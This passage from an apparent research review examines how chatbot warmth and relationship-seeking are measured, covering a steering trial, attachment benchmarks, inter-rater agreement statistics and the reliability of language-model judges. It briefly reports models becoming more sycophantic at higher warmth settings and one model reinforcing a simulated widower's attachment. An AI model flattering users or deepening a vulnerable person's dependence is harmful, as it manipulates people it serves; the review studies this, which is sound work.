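| AI more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | Highest at moderate settings |
| Would seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Highest at moderate settings |
| AI assistants *seem* conscious | +11.0 | Non-linear |
| AI assistants *are* conscious | +4.9 | Linear |

Equal steps in the model's warmth did not produce equal changes in most outcomes, and the pattern varied by outcome. People liked the most relationship-seeking version less than the moderate one, but belief in AI consciousness followed a linear trend. Helpfulness barely differed between the two sides of the warmth scale (+0.2, not significant).

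To describe the curves, the researchers fitted polynomials with terms in λ, λ² and λ³. For likeability and engagingness, the first coefficient was positive and the other two were negative. A made-up formula of this kind is

rating = 60 + 8λ − 3λ² − 5λ³

which gives these ratings at the five settings:

| λ | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 54.0 | 55.9 | 60.0 | 62.6 | 60.0 |

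Even a well-run experiment with only two versions of the model would reach a conclusion that depended on which two it compared. Comparing −1 with 1 suggests that relationship-seeking raises ratings by 6 points. Comparing 0 with 1 suggests that it has no effect, and comparing 0.5 with 1 suggests that it lowers them.

Kirk and colleagues put the peak at λ = 0.5, but the nearest other settings they tested were 0 and 1, so the true peak could be somewhat lower or higher. They also write that current models are closest to the dose with the greatest impact, but the median of 0.27 is only slightly closer to 0.5 than to 0, and the lower end of its interval, 0.21, is closer to 0.

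#### The same dose, a month later

The effect of the setting also changed over time. After the first session, people at positive settings found the model 11 points more engaging than people at negative settings did. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points because the relationship-seeking versions had become less engaging to people and the colder ones more so. Sadness at the end of the week increased at all settings, and more steeply at higher λ. In the single-session trial, the setting had no significant effect on whether people wanted AI companionship a month later.

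A table therefore could not convert a text score into an effect on users without also accounting for at least the outcome and the length of exposure.

One measure recorded whether people chose to say goodbye to the model at the end of the study or leave at once for the same pay. In the four-week trial, 44% stayed to say goodbye. The rate was highest at moderately positive settings, but it was also raised at λ = −1, so the averages for positive and negative settings didn't differ significantly. People may have stayed for reasons other than fondness. At λ = −1, 15.8% felt more negative about the model after the goodbye, compared with 2.0 to 3.5% at the other settings.

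The trial's main measure was a single weekly question about feeling sad that the conversations were finished, so "attachment" may be too strong a word for what it measured. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies, which concluded that the studies fall short of showing true attachment or behavioural addiction to robots and chatbots. The trial's dose-response curve doesn't depend on whether the sadness reflects attachment, but we should read it as a curve for sadness.

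### Why HumT pointed the other way

In the preference data scored with HumT, the replies people preferred had a slightly less human-like tone. This is compatible with the trial, in which people preferred moderately relationship-seeking models to cold ones.

The peak in the curve is unlikely to explain the conflict. If most of the replies in the preference data were beyond the peak, people would usually prefer the less relationship-seeking of two replies, as they prefer 0.5 to 1 in the made-up example. But the 100-model comparison places the median 2025 model below the peak, and earlier models were less relationship-seeking on average. PRISM, the dataset with the largest HumT difference, dates from 2024. Fatigue doesn't explain the conflict either, because choosing between two replies takes little time, and relationship-seeking was most appealing at the start.

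More probably, the two studies measured different things. HumT scores the tone of a reply's opening, and a hesitant "Maybe it's Lilongwe?" can sound human without any attempt to build a relationship. The tasks also differed. Someone choosing between two answers probably cares which is more useful, and λ made almost no difference to helpfulness. The same person could prefer the plainer answer and still enjoy a ten-minute chat with a friendly model more.

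People's tastes also differ, so an average depends on who is in the sample. Before the trials, Kirk and colleagues asked participants what they wanted from an AI assistant and sorted them into "sceptics" (44%), whose acceptance of relationship-seeking AI averaged 33.8 out of 100, and "enthusiasts" (56%), who averaged 58.0. They also analysed the preferences that people had described in their own words for PRISM. These varied mainly from traits such as "cheeky" and "affectionate" to traits such as "technical" and "analytical".

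Computing HumT for the steered replies would help separate these explanations. If HumT rises with λ, the two scales overlap, and the difference in preferences must come mainly from the tasks or the people. If HumT hardly changes, the two results don't conflict.

### What a single λ leaves out

A λ of 0.27 for another developer's model is only a score and doesn't describe how the model works. Researchers can't add Llama's vector to GPT or Claude, and a vector trained on another open model would have its own unit and zero. Like any total score, λ also doesn't show the mix of cues behind it.

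The calibration can't reveal that mix because it checked only the overall impression. None of the six sliders measures whether the model claimed to have a feeling or a past. People may have moved all six because the replies became warmer, even if the model invented experiences only at the highest settings. Sycophancy also rose with λ, so the vector changes more than its definition covers.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that people may have recoiled from λ = 1 because of excessive displays of emotion or claims of lived experience. If so, the fall in likeability after 0.5 might have little to do with warmth. If warmth makes a chatbot more likeable at every level but an invented backstory makes it less likeable, a model that became warmer without inventing a past could become steadily more popular. A developer who stopped at the equivalent of 0.5 would then have stopped too early. Labelling each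 cue separately in replies at all five settings would test this, and the study's data are public.

*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) criticizes single warmth scores for a different reason, arguing that they confuse a warm tone with real support. In one illustration, a user about to get married admits that marriage terrifies her. The warmest-sounding reply calls her "sweetheart" and tells her that she and her fiancé will be very happy, and she stops confiding in it. A more restrained reply takes the fear seriously, and she explains that she is afraid of losing control of her life. Liu and colleagues therefore treat warmth as style and leave it out of the ten capabilities they score. Among the 28 chatbots and companions they tested, those built for role-play ranked near the bottom. A high λ shouldn't be read as a sign either that a model is good at supporting people or that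 it is harmful.

### Models released since

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the steering trials or placed models released in 2026 on the λ scale. The upward trend may have continued, or developers may have reversed it. The closest newer evidence is from *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models that were freely available in April 2026. A language model played users who became increasingly attached to the chatbot over up to twelve turns. Judge models scored each reply from 0 (maintaining a boundary) to 3 (actively reinforcing the attachment).

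The two Claude models scored lowest, the two GPT models came next, and the Gemini and Grok models scored highest. Gemini 3 Flash told Ray, a simulated widower, that he was "never 'gone' from my perspective". Models from the same developer tended to score alike regardless of size, so Singh and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how developers train their models' conversational style.

Two judges rated the eight models, which gives some idea of how far a comparison with one judge can be trusted. They put the models in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.98). But the highest average was 7.1 times the lowest by the first judge's ratings and 2.4 times by the second's, mostly because the second judge rarely gave a 0. By analogy, the order of the 100 models is probably more reliable than the sizes of the gaps between them.

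A reference standard might recover some of those distances. Researchers could run the steered Llama through *CoMPASS* at each of its five settings and have both judges score it alongside the other models. If the judges differ only because the second avoids zeros for every model, it will avoid them for Llama too, and both judges should place each of the other models at about the same λ. If they still disagree about the Claude models, at least one judge is treating Claude's replies differently from Llama's, and converting the scores to λ won't correct that.

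## How far human raters agree

Each method described so far relies on human judgement at some point. Human ratings established what the steered Llama's settings meant, and human labels were the standard for checking AnthroBench's judge models and HumT. If people disagree about whether a reply is empathetic, it is unclear what an automated score should match.

### Correcting for chance

Percentage agreement is the share of texts to which two raters give the same label. It is easy to understand, but it can be high when the raters have found almost none of the same cues. Suppose two people check 100 replies for a common cue and then for a rare one, with these invented results:

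| | Common cue | Rare cue |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 20 | 1 |
| Only the first rater says yes | 10 | 2 |
| Only the second rater says yes | 10 | 2 |
| Both say no | 60 | 95 |
| Percentage agreement | 80% | 96% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 58% | 94% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Positive agreement | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own rate of yeses but handed them out at random:

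κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the common cue, each rater says yes 30% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.3² + 0.7², or 58%. The raters agree 22 points more often than chance, out of a possible 42, so kappa is 0.52. For the rare cue, chance agreement is 94%, so raters can exceed it by at most 6 points.

Positive agreement ignores the texts that both raters marked no. It is twice the number of joint yeses divided by the two raters' total yeses. In the rare-cue example, this is 2 out of 6. *Not What, But How* used it instead of kappa because its cues were rare. But positive agreement doesn't correct for chance, so two raters who say yes to everything get a perfect score.

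Researchers call the combination of high percentage agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), kappa fell to 0.000 on some sets of labels because one annotator had given every item the same label. The paper therefore also reports Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and stayed high. The zero kappa is still informative, because an annotator who gives every item the same label hasn't shown any ability to tell the items apart.

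Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters by counting the pairs who agree on each text. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha works with any number of raters and tolerates missing ratings. Researchers can also choose how much weight it gives each disagreement. The binary form gives every mismatch a weight of 1, which is harsh on a five-point warmth scale, where 4 against 5 is a near miss and 1 against 5 is not. The interval form squares the difference, so these two disagreements get weights of 1 and 16. The ordinal form measures distance by how many of the ratings lie between the two scores, so it doesn't assume equal steps. Weighted kappa also gives partial credit for near misses, but it handles only two raters.

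For continuous scores, the usual choice is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the texts rather than from the raters or noise. Its versions can give very different values. Suppose one rater scores three replies 2, 3 and 4 for warmth, and a more generous rater scores them 3, 4 and 5. The ICC for consistency is 1, because the raters rank and space the replies identically, but the ICC for absolute agreement is 0.67, because they never give the same reply the same score. Researchers also need to say whether an ICC describes one rater or the average of several, since averages are more reliable.

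James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, matches the statistics to kinds of data roughly as follows:

| Scores | Suitable statistics | What to report with them |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Cohen's kappa for two raters; Fleiss' kappa or binary alpha for more | How common the cue is; positive agreement if it is rare |
| Ordered steps, such as 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa for two raters; ordinal alpha for more | How the statistic weights near misses |
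| Continuous, such as a slider | ICC or interval alpha | Consistency or absolute agreement; one rater or an average |

### AnthroBench's raters

Ibrahim and colleagues asked 37 professional raters to label 924 dialogue turns from AnthroBench. Three raters judged whether each behaviour was present in a turn, and they saw both the user's message and the model's. The sample included extra examples of rare behaviours.

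The table groups the thirteen behaviours under the cue that each fits best, though some placements are loose. Empathy and validation are only the closest matches for warmth, and agency, which means setting and pursuing goals, isn't quite a feeling. The last column is derived from the other two and isn't in the paper.

| Cue | Behaviour | Agreement | Alpha | Implied share of yeses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
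| Warmth | Validation | 69.86% | 0.265 | 29% or 71% |
| | Empathy | 55.57% | 0.111 | about 50% |
| Invented backstory | Personal history | 87.45% | 0.616 | 21% |
| | Physical movement | 84.41% | 0.545 | 22% |
| | Personal relationships | 91.77% | 0.488 | 9% |
| | Physical embodiment | 85.19% | 0.415 | 15% |
| | Sensory input | 79.25% | 0.353 | 20% |
| Claimed feeling | Emotions | 71.30% | 0.307 | 29% |
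| | Sentience | 68.85% | 0.274 | 31% |
| | Agency | 71.68% | 0.249 | 25% |
| | Desires | 76.84% | 0.233 | 19% |
| Relational framing | Relatability | 61.44% | 0.201 | 41% or 59% |
| | Explicit relationship reference | 95.57% | 0.101 | 2.5% |

Explicit references to a friendship or romance with the user have the highest percentage agreement and the lowest alpha because raters rarely say yes to them. Raters disagreed on 4.43% of comparisons. An alpha of 0.101 means that this was 89.9% of the disagreement expected by chance, so the expected disagreement was about 4.9%. If raters say yes at a rate *p*, two randomly chosen ratings differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which equals 4.9% when *p* is about 2.5%.

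The same steps for personal history give an expected disagreement of 12.55% ÷ 0.384, or about 33%, and a rate of about 21%. These rates are approximate because the calculation omits alpha's small-sample correction and assumes that every turn had all three ratings. They describe the enriched sample, not ordinary AnthroBench conversations. The equation also has two solutions, since a cue in 29% of ratings produces the same expected disagreement as one in 71%. The smaller figure is clearly right for rare behaviours, but the larger one is plausible for validation, because the judge models found validation in over half of every model's messages.

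Imbalanced labels can lower alpha even when raw agreement is high, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, but the low alpha for relationship references also arose because raters often failed to identify the same cases. The implied rate gives about 70 yeses in 2,772 ratings. About 61 turns must have had split votes to produce the observed disagreement, so at most about three turns can have had three yeses. When one rater saw a reference to a relationship, the chance that another rater of the same turn also saw it was only about 12%, compared with about 70% for personal history.

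An imbalance between yes and no votes can't explain the result for empathy, because raters said yes about half the time. The three raters split on roughly 616 of the 924 turns, compared with about 693 expected if each had voted by coin toss.

Whether these alphas are acceptable depends on which thresholds we use. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a guide that calls anything below 0.67 poor, and all thirteen behaviours fall below that. Under another common convention, 0.616 counts as "substantial". James notes that no set of thresholds is universally accepted, and it makes more sense to compare behaviours within one study.

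### Why raters agree more about a childhood than about empathy

Raters only have to find a claim to label personal history, but for empathy they have to judge whether a reply shows what AnthroBench defines as "understanding of and attunement to" the user's emotional state. A reply such as "That sounds really hard" could show understanding or just be a stock phrase.

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, found the same pattern among experts. Three experts rated 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The researchers used 21 questions from four rating schemes and measured agreement with weighted kappa. The median for each question is the middle value of the three pairs of experts:

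| What the experts rated | Median weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Giving practical advice | 0.77 |
| Asking about the person's experiences | 0.76 |
| Shifting the focus to oneself | 0.70 |
| Expressing warmth, compassion or concern | 0.53 |
| Showing understanding by paraphrasing | 0.43 |
| Communicating an understanding of the person's feelings | 0.29 |

Agreement was higher when experts could look for a visible marker, such as a question or a piece of advice, and lower when they had to judge the speaker's intentions. One supporter in the study wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts thought this dismissed the other person's feelings by treating them as something everybody has. One of four crowdworkers agreed, but the others saw validation, encouragement to say more, and understanding.

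Splitting empathy into smaller parts may help raters agree. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), three raters looked for specific tactics, such as advice and self-disclosure, in 787 sentences from 100 replies. Each phrase could have only one label, so when a phrase contained two cues, one was missed. The raters' average alpha was 0.78, far above AnthroBench's 0.111 for empathy as a whole. The texts and raters also differed, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the narrower categories.

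### What narrow wording can achieve

In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested agreement on rules with unusually precise wording. Their benchmark checks chatbots' replies for violations of a design code, such as invented personal details. Under the rule on claimed feelings, raters ignore "I'd be happy to help" and "that sounds frustrating" and count only claims of subjective emotional experience. By contrast, AnthroBench defines emotions as "strong feelings", which leaves raters to decide how strong a feeling must be to count.

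In the first of two studies, six people worked in pairs on 90 replies, 30 per pair. They agreed on 88.9% of replies, with a pooled kappa of 0.76, although the three pairs ranged from 0.63 to 0.93. The second study covered 180 new replies, 20 for each of nine rules. Agreement was 86.7% and kappa 0.73. For binary labels from two raters, kappa and alpha are nearly the same, so we can set some of the results beside AnthroBench's:

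| EUDAIMONIA rule | Kappa | Nearest AnthroBench behaviour | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated personal information | 0.90 | Personal history | 0.616 |
| Emotional expression | 0.68 | Emotions | 0.307 |
| Relationship encouragement | 0.63 | Explicit relationship reference | 0.101 |

The last pair is only a loose match, because the EUDAIMONIA rule concerns chatbots that present themselves as a replacement for human company.

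EUDAIMONIA's sample was also more balanced, which tends to raise kappa, but this explains little of the gap for the first two rows. Raters disagreed on 15% of replies for emotional expression. If they had disagreed equally often in a sample where 29% of replies showed the cue, the rate implied for AnthroBench, their kappa would still have been about 0.64. The choice of raters is a more serious difference. Huang and colleagues used members of their own research group, who may share an understanding of the rules that outsiders lack. There were also only 20 replies per rule, so one more disagreement would have lowered the kappa of 0.90 to about 0.80.

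Precise wording didn't always produce high agreement. The rule against "intentional human speech" lists eight patterns, including slang, filler words and interjections, but raters applying it reached a kappa of only 0.47. They again had to judge intention, in this case whether phrases such as "honestly" and "here's the thing" served to make the chatbot seem human or to help it communicate.

Raters agree more under the narrow rule for feelings also because it leaves out weak cases. On a graded scale, "Glad to help" is a slight claimed feeling, and raters would have to distinguish it from both no claim and a moderate one. EUDAIMONIA's kappa shows only that people can apply one clear boundary.

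### Error or different readers

One way to interpret disagreement is as error. Each text has a true score, and raters miss it because they are tired, misread the instructions or are stricter than others. For numerical ratings, we can write this as

rating = the text's score + the rater's leniency + noise

Averaging scores from more raters compensates for low agreement. If one rater has reliability *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of *k* raters a reliability of *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). If we treat AnthroBench's alphas as single-rater reliabilities, reaching 0.8 would take three raters for personal history and about 32 for empathy.

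Under the other interpretation, readers differ in what they find warm or empathetic, and none of them has made a mistake:

rating = the text's score *for that reader* + noise

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) builds a statistical framework around this distinction and keeps the noise term in both cases, since a person with a settled view can still slip or find a particular text ambiguous. When readers' settled views differ, averaging removes the noise but not those differences. Suppose half of all readers give "You've got a friend in me" a 5 for warmth and half give it a 1. A thousand raters would give us a very precise estimate of the mean, 3, but none of them would have chosen that score. Recruiting more of the first group would raise the mean even though the text hadn't changed.

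*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of people's preferences between chatbot replies. More than 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and the analysis attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error. Annotators can also have stable habits. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) describes people who differ in how often they use each label, as well as in how they read particular items.

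Having people rate the same texts twice helps to separate stable differences between raters from noise. If someone gives a reply a 2 both times while others give it a 4, the difference is stable, but if their rating changes, the change is noise. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, repeated 180 words and phrases after intervals of minutes to days. Raters changed 37% of their scores for how positive or negative a term was, by an average of 1.27 points on a nine-point scale. So much of the disagreement between people may be no greater than one person's disagreement with themselves. A stable difference isn't necessarily legitimate, though, because a rater can misunderstand the instructions the same way twice.

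Deciding whose ratings should count is harder. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), some people rated a deliberately unempathetic exercise coach as the most empathetic version, although the researchers thought the difference obvious. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. One of the datasets also included ratings from the people who had asked for support. On six of nine questions, the crowdworkers came closer to those ratings than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. Kumar and colleagues caution that the support-seekers and the crowdworkers may both tend to rate generously.

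A single true score makes the most sense for invented backstory, because raters are judging what the text asserts. A rater who overlooks a mention of the model's sister has made an error. For empathy and warmth, researchers should state who the readers were ("trained raters", "adults in Britain") and show the spread of their answers. Experts may still be the right choice for judging whether a reply follows a counselling technique, but they are a poor substitute for users in judging how a reply comes across.

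### Sliders, rankings and best-worst choices

Some disagreement comes from the rating scale itself. Two people can find a reply equally warm, but one rates it 3 and the other 4. Comparing texts directly avoids this problem. In best-worst scaling, raters see four texts and pick the one with the most of an attribute and the one with the least. These two choices settle the order of five of the six possible pairs, all except the middle two texts. A text's score is the share of its appearances in which raters picked it as the most, minus the share in which they picked it as the least. If they chose a reply as warmest in 30% of its appearances and as coldest in 5%, it scores 0.25.

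Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared best-worst scaling with a nine-point rating scale on 3,207 English words and phrases, collecting the same number of answers for each method. They split each method's answers randomly into halves and checked how closely the rankings from the two halves agreed. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings, and best-worst scaling needed only 30% as many answers to reach 0.95. The difference was much larger for difficult phrases, such as positive phrases containing a negation ("nothing wrong"), where the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings.

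Sentiment isn't a relational cue, however. The closest test measured intimacy, in a pilot for *SemEval 2023 Task 9* (2022), a competition on predicting how intimate tweets are. Alpha was 0.38 on a five-point scale, 0.36 for best-worst choices and 0.25 on a seven-point scale. But alpha may understate the reliability of best-worst scaling. *Quantifying Intimacy in Language* (2020) explains that raters have to pick one text even when several in a set are about equally intimate. Their choices then conflict, which lowers alpha, although over many sets the texts correctly end up with similar scores. Split-half correlation is therefore a better test of this format.

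*Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that raters agreed no more closely with a slider than with a seven-point scale. Ten people rated the sentiment of each of 100 product reviews in each of three formats. The single-rater ICC was 0.74 for both the seven-point scale and the slider, and 0.64 for a blank line on which raters clicked. Averaging ten raters' scores mattered far more than format, raising the ICCs to 0.96, 0.96 and 0.94.

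*Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (Santhanam and Shaikh, 2019) found a larger effect from giving raters a reference point. Forty crowdworkers used each rating format. In one, a human-written reply had a fixed score of 100, and raters scored three chatbot replies relative to it, from 0 to 999. For readability, the ICC for absolute agreement was 0.95 with this format, compared with 0.75 for best-worst ranking and 0.59 for a six-point scale. For coherence, the figures were 0.92, 0.80 and 0.77.

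The reference point may have artificially created some of this agreement. Ratings of readability and coherence correlated at 0.79 when raters had the reference point, but only at 0.1 on the six-point scale. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect that raters relied on the number 100 when judging both. If so, raters agreed more partly because they distinguished less between the two attributes. The readability ICC of 0.95 was also the only full-group ICC that the researchers did not mark as statistically significant.

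Choosing between two texts is even simpler. In *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), two researchers compared 400 pairs of dialogues and chose the one after which a user would be more likely to return. Their kappa was 0.83. Both were experienced in the field, and the study reports no kappa for the same two people using a rating scale, so the format may not fully explain their agreement.

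Best-worst scores also show only how a reply compares with the others in its set, not how strong the cue is. If all the replies are gushing, the least gushing one scores near −1, just as a curt reply would in an ordinary mix. The method can't record that a cue is absent, either. Researchers could first ask whether a reply contains the cue, then use best-worst choices only for the replies that do.

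No published study seems to compare these formats for rating warmth, claimed feelings or relational framing in chatbot replies. A simple study could have three groups judge the same 200 replies, each using a five-point scale, a slider or best-worst choices, then repeat some of the judgments a week later. Including replies from the steered Llama at known settings would also show whether the format with the highest agreement best recovers the intended order.

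## How reliable language models are as judges

Collecting human ratings is slow, so language models did most of the scoring in the studies described so far. Three judge models labelled AnthroBench's messages, one labelled FRANZ's million replies, and GPT-4.1 alone placed 100 models on the λ scale. When researchers call a judge reliable, they may mean that it gives the same scores when rerun, that it agrees with other judges, that it agrees with people, or that its scores are right. A judge can meet some of these standards and fail others. For example, two judges that gave every reply a 3 for warmth would be perfectly consistent and agree with each other, but their scores wouldn't distinguish warm replies from cold ones.

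### Repeating a score

Judges usually answer consistently when the same request is repeated. AnthroBench's judges nearly always gave the same yes-or-no answer three times. Scores on a long scale vary more between calls, but usually much less than they vary between texts. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models score 977 Brazilian school essays three times each, from 0 to 1,000. For nine models, at least 80% of the variation in single-call scores came from differences between essays rather than chance differences between calls. The other three reached that level when two calls were averaged. Much of the remaining inconsistency came from the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word.

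Small changes to a judge's instructions are a harder test of its reliability. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges the same texts with slightly different prompts, adding typos, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. They estimated each text's underlying quality from all its scores, then measured how much quality varied among texts with the same score. If a judge is stable, this spread should be about the same for every version of the prompt. They allowed the spread to vary by 10%, and no judge stayed within that limit on every criterion.

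More detailed instructions often reduced the variation in ratings. When GPT-4o rated how natural a reply sounded, the variation fell from 28% to 10% with a detailed prompt, and to 1% when the model also had to reason before scoring. But for GPT-4o mini, adding the reasoning step raised the variation from 21% to 47%.

### Agreeing with one another

Close agreement between model judges can be misleading. In *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (Zhou, Guan and Zhang, 2026), language models played friends or romantic partners, and two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5, rated the conversations. Four volunteers also rated 192 of the conversations, covering six versions of the models. Kendall's W, which measures how closely raters' rankings match on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.971 for the judges and 0.579 for the volunteers.

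The two values aren't directly comparable, because W depends on the number of raters. Random rankings give an average W of 0.5 with two raters and 0.25 with four. We can convert W into the average rank correlation between pairs of raters with (*m*W − 1) ÷ (*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of raters. This gives 0.94 for the judges and 0.44 for the people, so the judges still agree more after the conversion. However, the comparison uses only six versions, and the judges' rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent versions.

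Although the judges agreed with each other, each one's ranking correlated at only 0.545 with the average human ranking. Both judges gave first place to a version of DeepSeek instructed to act like someone anxious about being rejected. One volunteer also ranked it first, but the other three ranked it fourth or fifth. The biggest difference was in emotional support, where the judges gave it 4.77 out of 5 and the volunteers gave it 3.59, though only 11 of its conversations had a support score. Across all six versions, the judges' average support scores ranged from 2.33 to 4.77, while the volunteers' ranged only from 3.48 to 3.91. The two *CoMPASS* judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.98, but they may also differ from the ranking people would give.

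Language-model judges don't always agree with each other. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six model judges and twelve graduate students rate the same items. For ratings of summary quality, the intraclass correlation was 0.57 for the judges' average and 0.93 for the students'. Part of this gap comes from averaging over more students than judges, but the Spearman–Brown estimate for a single rater is still only about 0.18 for the judges, compared with 0.53 for the students.

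#### Nine judges, about two votes

Researchers often use several judges, hoping their errors will cancel out, but this works only if the judges make different errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

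For every two judges, Kohli calculated phi, the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if one judge's errors say nothing about the other's and 1 if they make exactly the same errors. The average was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the number of effective votes approaches 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6, as *k* grows. Kohli estimates that ten people would provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset.

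The judges all agreed on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If their errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. The majority vote was right for 72.0% of all pairs, barely more often than the best single judge, at 71.8%. Telling the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.456. Giving more accurate judges more weight added only 0.2 percentage points to the panel's accuracy.

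Kohli didn't test social cues, but if the errors of AnthroBench's three judges are as correlated as those of Kohli's nine, the three provide 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.391), or about 1.7, effective votes. Some of what Kohli counts as shared error may be a defensible reading of an ambiguous sentence, but this can't explain all of it, because the nine judges provided only 2.67 effective votes even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

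### Agreeing with people

Judges agree with people least where people disagree among themselves. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), three political scientists and 13 models labelled texts from 14 published studies, using the same written instructions. The researchers divided the studies by how well the three people agreed:

| Studies | Alpha among people | Alpha between models and people |
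|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The last column leaves out Mistral 7B, which did worse. The label closest to a relational cue was "emotive rhetoric", on which alpha among the three people was −0.022, slightly worse than chance. The models disagreed with one another mainly on the texts the people disagreed on. In one study, clearer instructions raised alpha among the people from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also improved.

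Nakamura and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't assume the person is right whenever a person and a model disagree. That seems fair, although the three people were the researchers themselves and had no training on the tasks. Their result is compatible with Kohli's, because a model can agree with a person about as well as a second person would and still make the same errors as other models. Thirteen model judges would then not be a substitute for thirteen people, even though one may be a fair substitute for one person.

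#### AnthroBench's judges, cue by cue

Ibrahim and colleagues report that AnthroBench's judges had a precision of 0.64 for empathy, 0.81 for sentience and 0.91 for personal history. Precision is the share of the judges' yes answers that matched the human majority. These figures are hard to interpret alone, because a judge answering yes at random would score higher on common cues than on rare ones. The last two columns below are rough estimates based on how often the human raters said yes and how well they agreed. These estimates assume that the raters were interchangeable and that the chance of a yes varied smoothly from turn to turn.

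| Cue | Judges' precision | Saying yes at random | One more person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Sentience | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Personal history | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.72 |

For all three cues, the judges seem to match the human majority better than an additional human rater would. Their precision for empathy is low mainly because the human labels it is measured against are unreliable. On the same assumptions, even a judge that always agreed with most people would reach a precision of only about 0.69, because the majority of three raters often differs from the majority of people. Precision also doesn't measure how many cues a judge misses, and it can rise if a judge marks only the obvious cases.

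The precision of 0.91 for personal history shouldn't be applied to ordinary chatbot output, because the sample included extra examples of rare cues. If about 20% of the sampled turns mentioned a personal history but only 2% of ordinary replies do, the judges' precision would drop to about 0.45, and more than half of the personal histories they reported would be false alarms. Researchers who count rare cues should have people check the replies that the judge marked yes, as well as a random sample of all replies.

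#### Empathy, flattery and conversation

In the study of empathic communication by Kumar and colleagues, language models came close to the experts' level of agreement across all four rating schemes and were more reliable than the crowdworkers. The experts agreed far more about advice than about understanding of feelings, so researchers should compare models with people question by question, as with AnthroBench.

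Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found similar evidence for flattery in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They used a model to rate how agreeable and flattering a chatbot was in thousands of conversations, and its ratings correlated strongly with those of research assistants. The correlation was also strong within each of the two versions of the chatbot, the standard one and one prompted to be more sycophantic, so the agreement reflected more than the difference between the versions.

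Judges did worse in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026). Professional writers produced everyday dialogues, models suggested the next turn, and five people rated whether each suggestion was reasonable and how well it matched the writer's content and style. The researchers found single judge models unreliable when compared with these ratings. A combination of judges and other signals, fitted to human ratings, improved the correlation by about 30%. Kohli's weighting schemes gained much less, perhaps because they combined only the votes of similar models.

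### An audit of essay scoring

The standard for a correct score depends on the cue. A reply's text is usually enough to tell whether it contains an invented backstory, but a warmth score is wrong only if it differs from how readers perceive the reply. A judge might rank replies for warmth in the same order as readers but score them all a point too low, and a correlation wouldn't reveal this.

Sunkavalli's audit is the most thorough study of such errors so far, although it covers essays rather than chatbot replies. Sunkavalli chose the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data. The twelve judges were models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba's Qwen family. They scored the 977 Brazilian essays on five official criteria, and eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays.

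#### Severity

Severity is a rater's constant tendency to score lower than others do. These five judges show the range on the Brazilian essays:

| Judge | Average difference from human scores (points out of 1,000) | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

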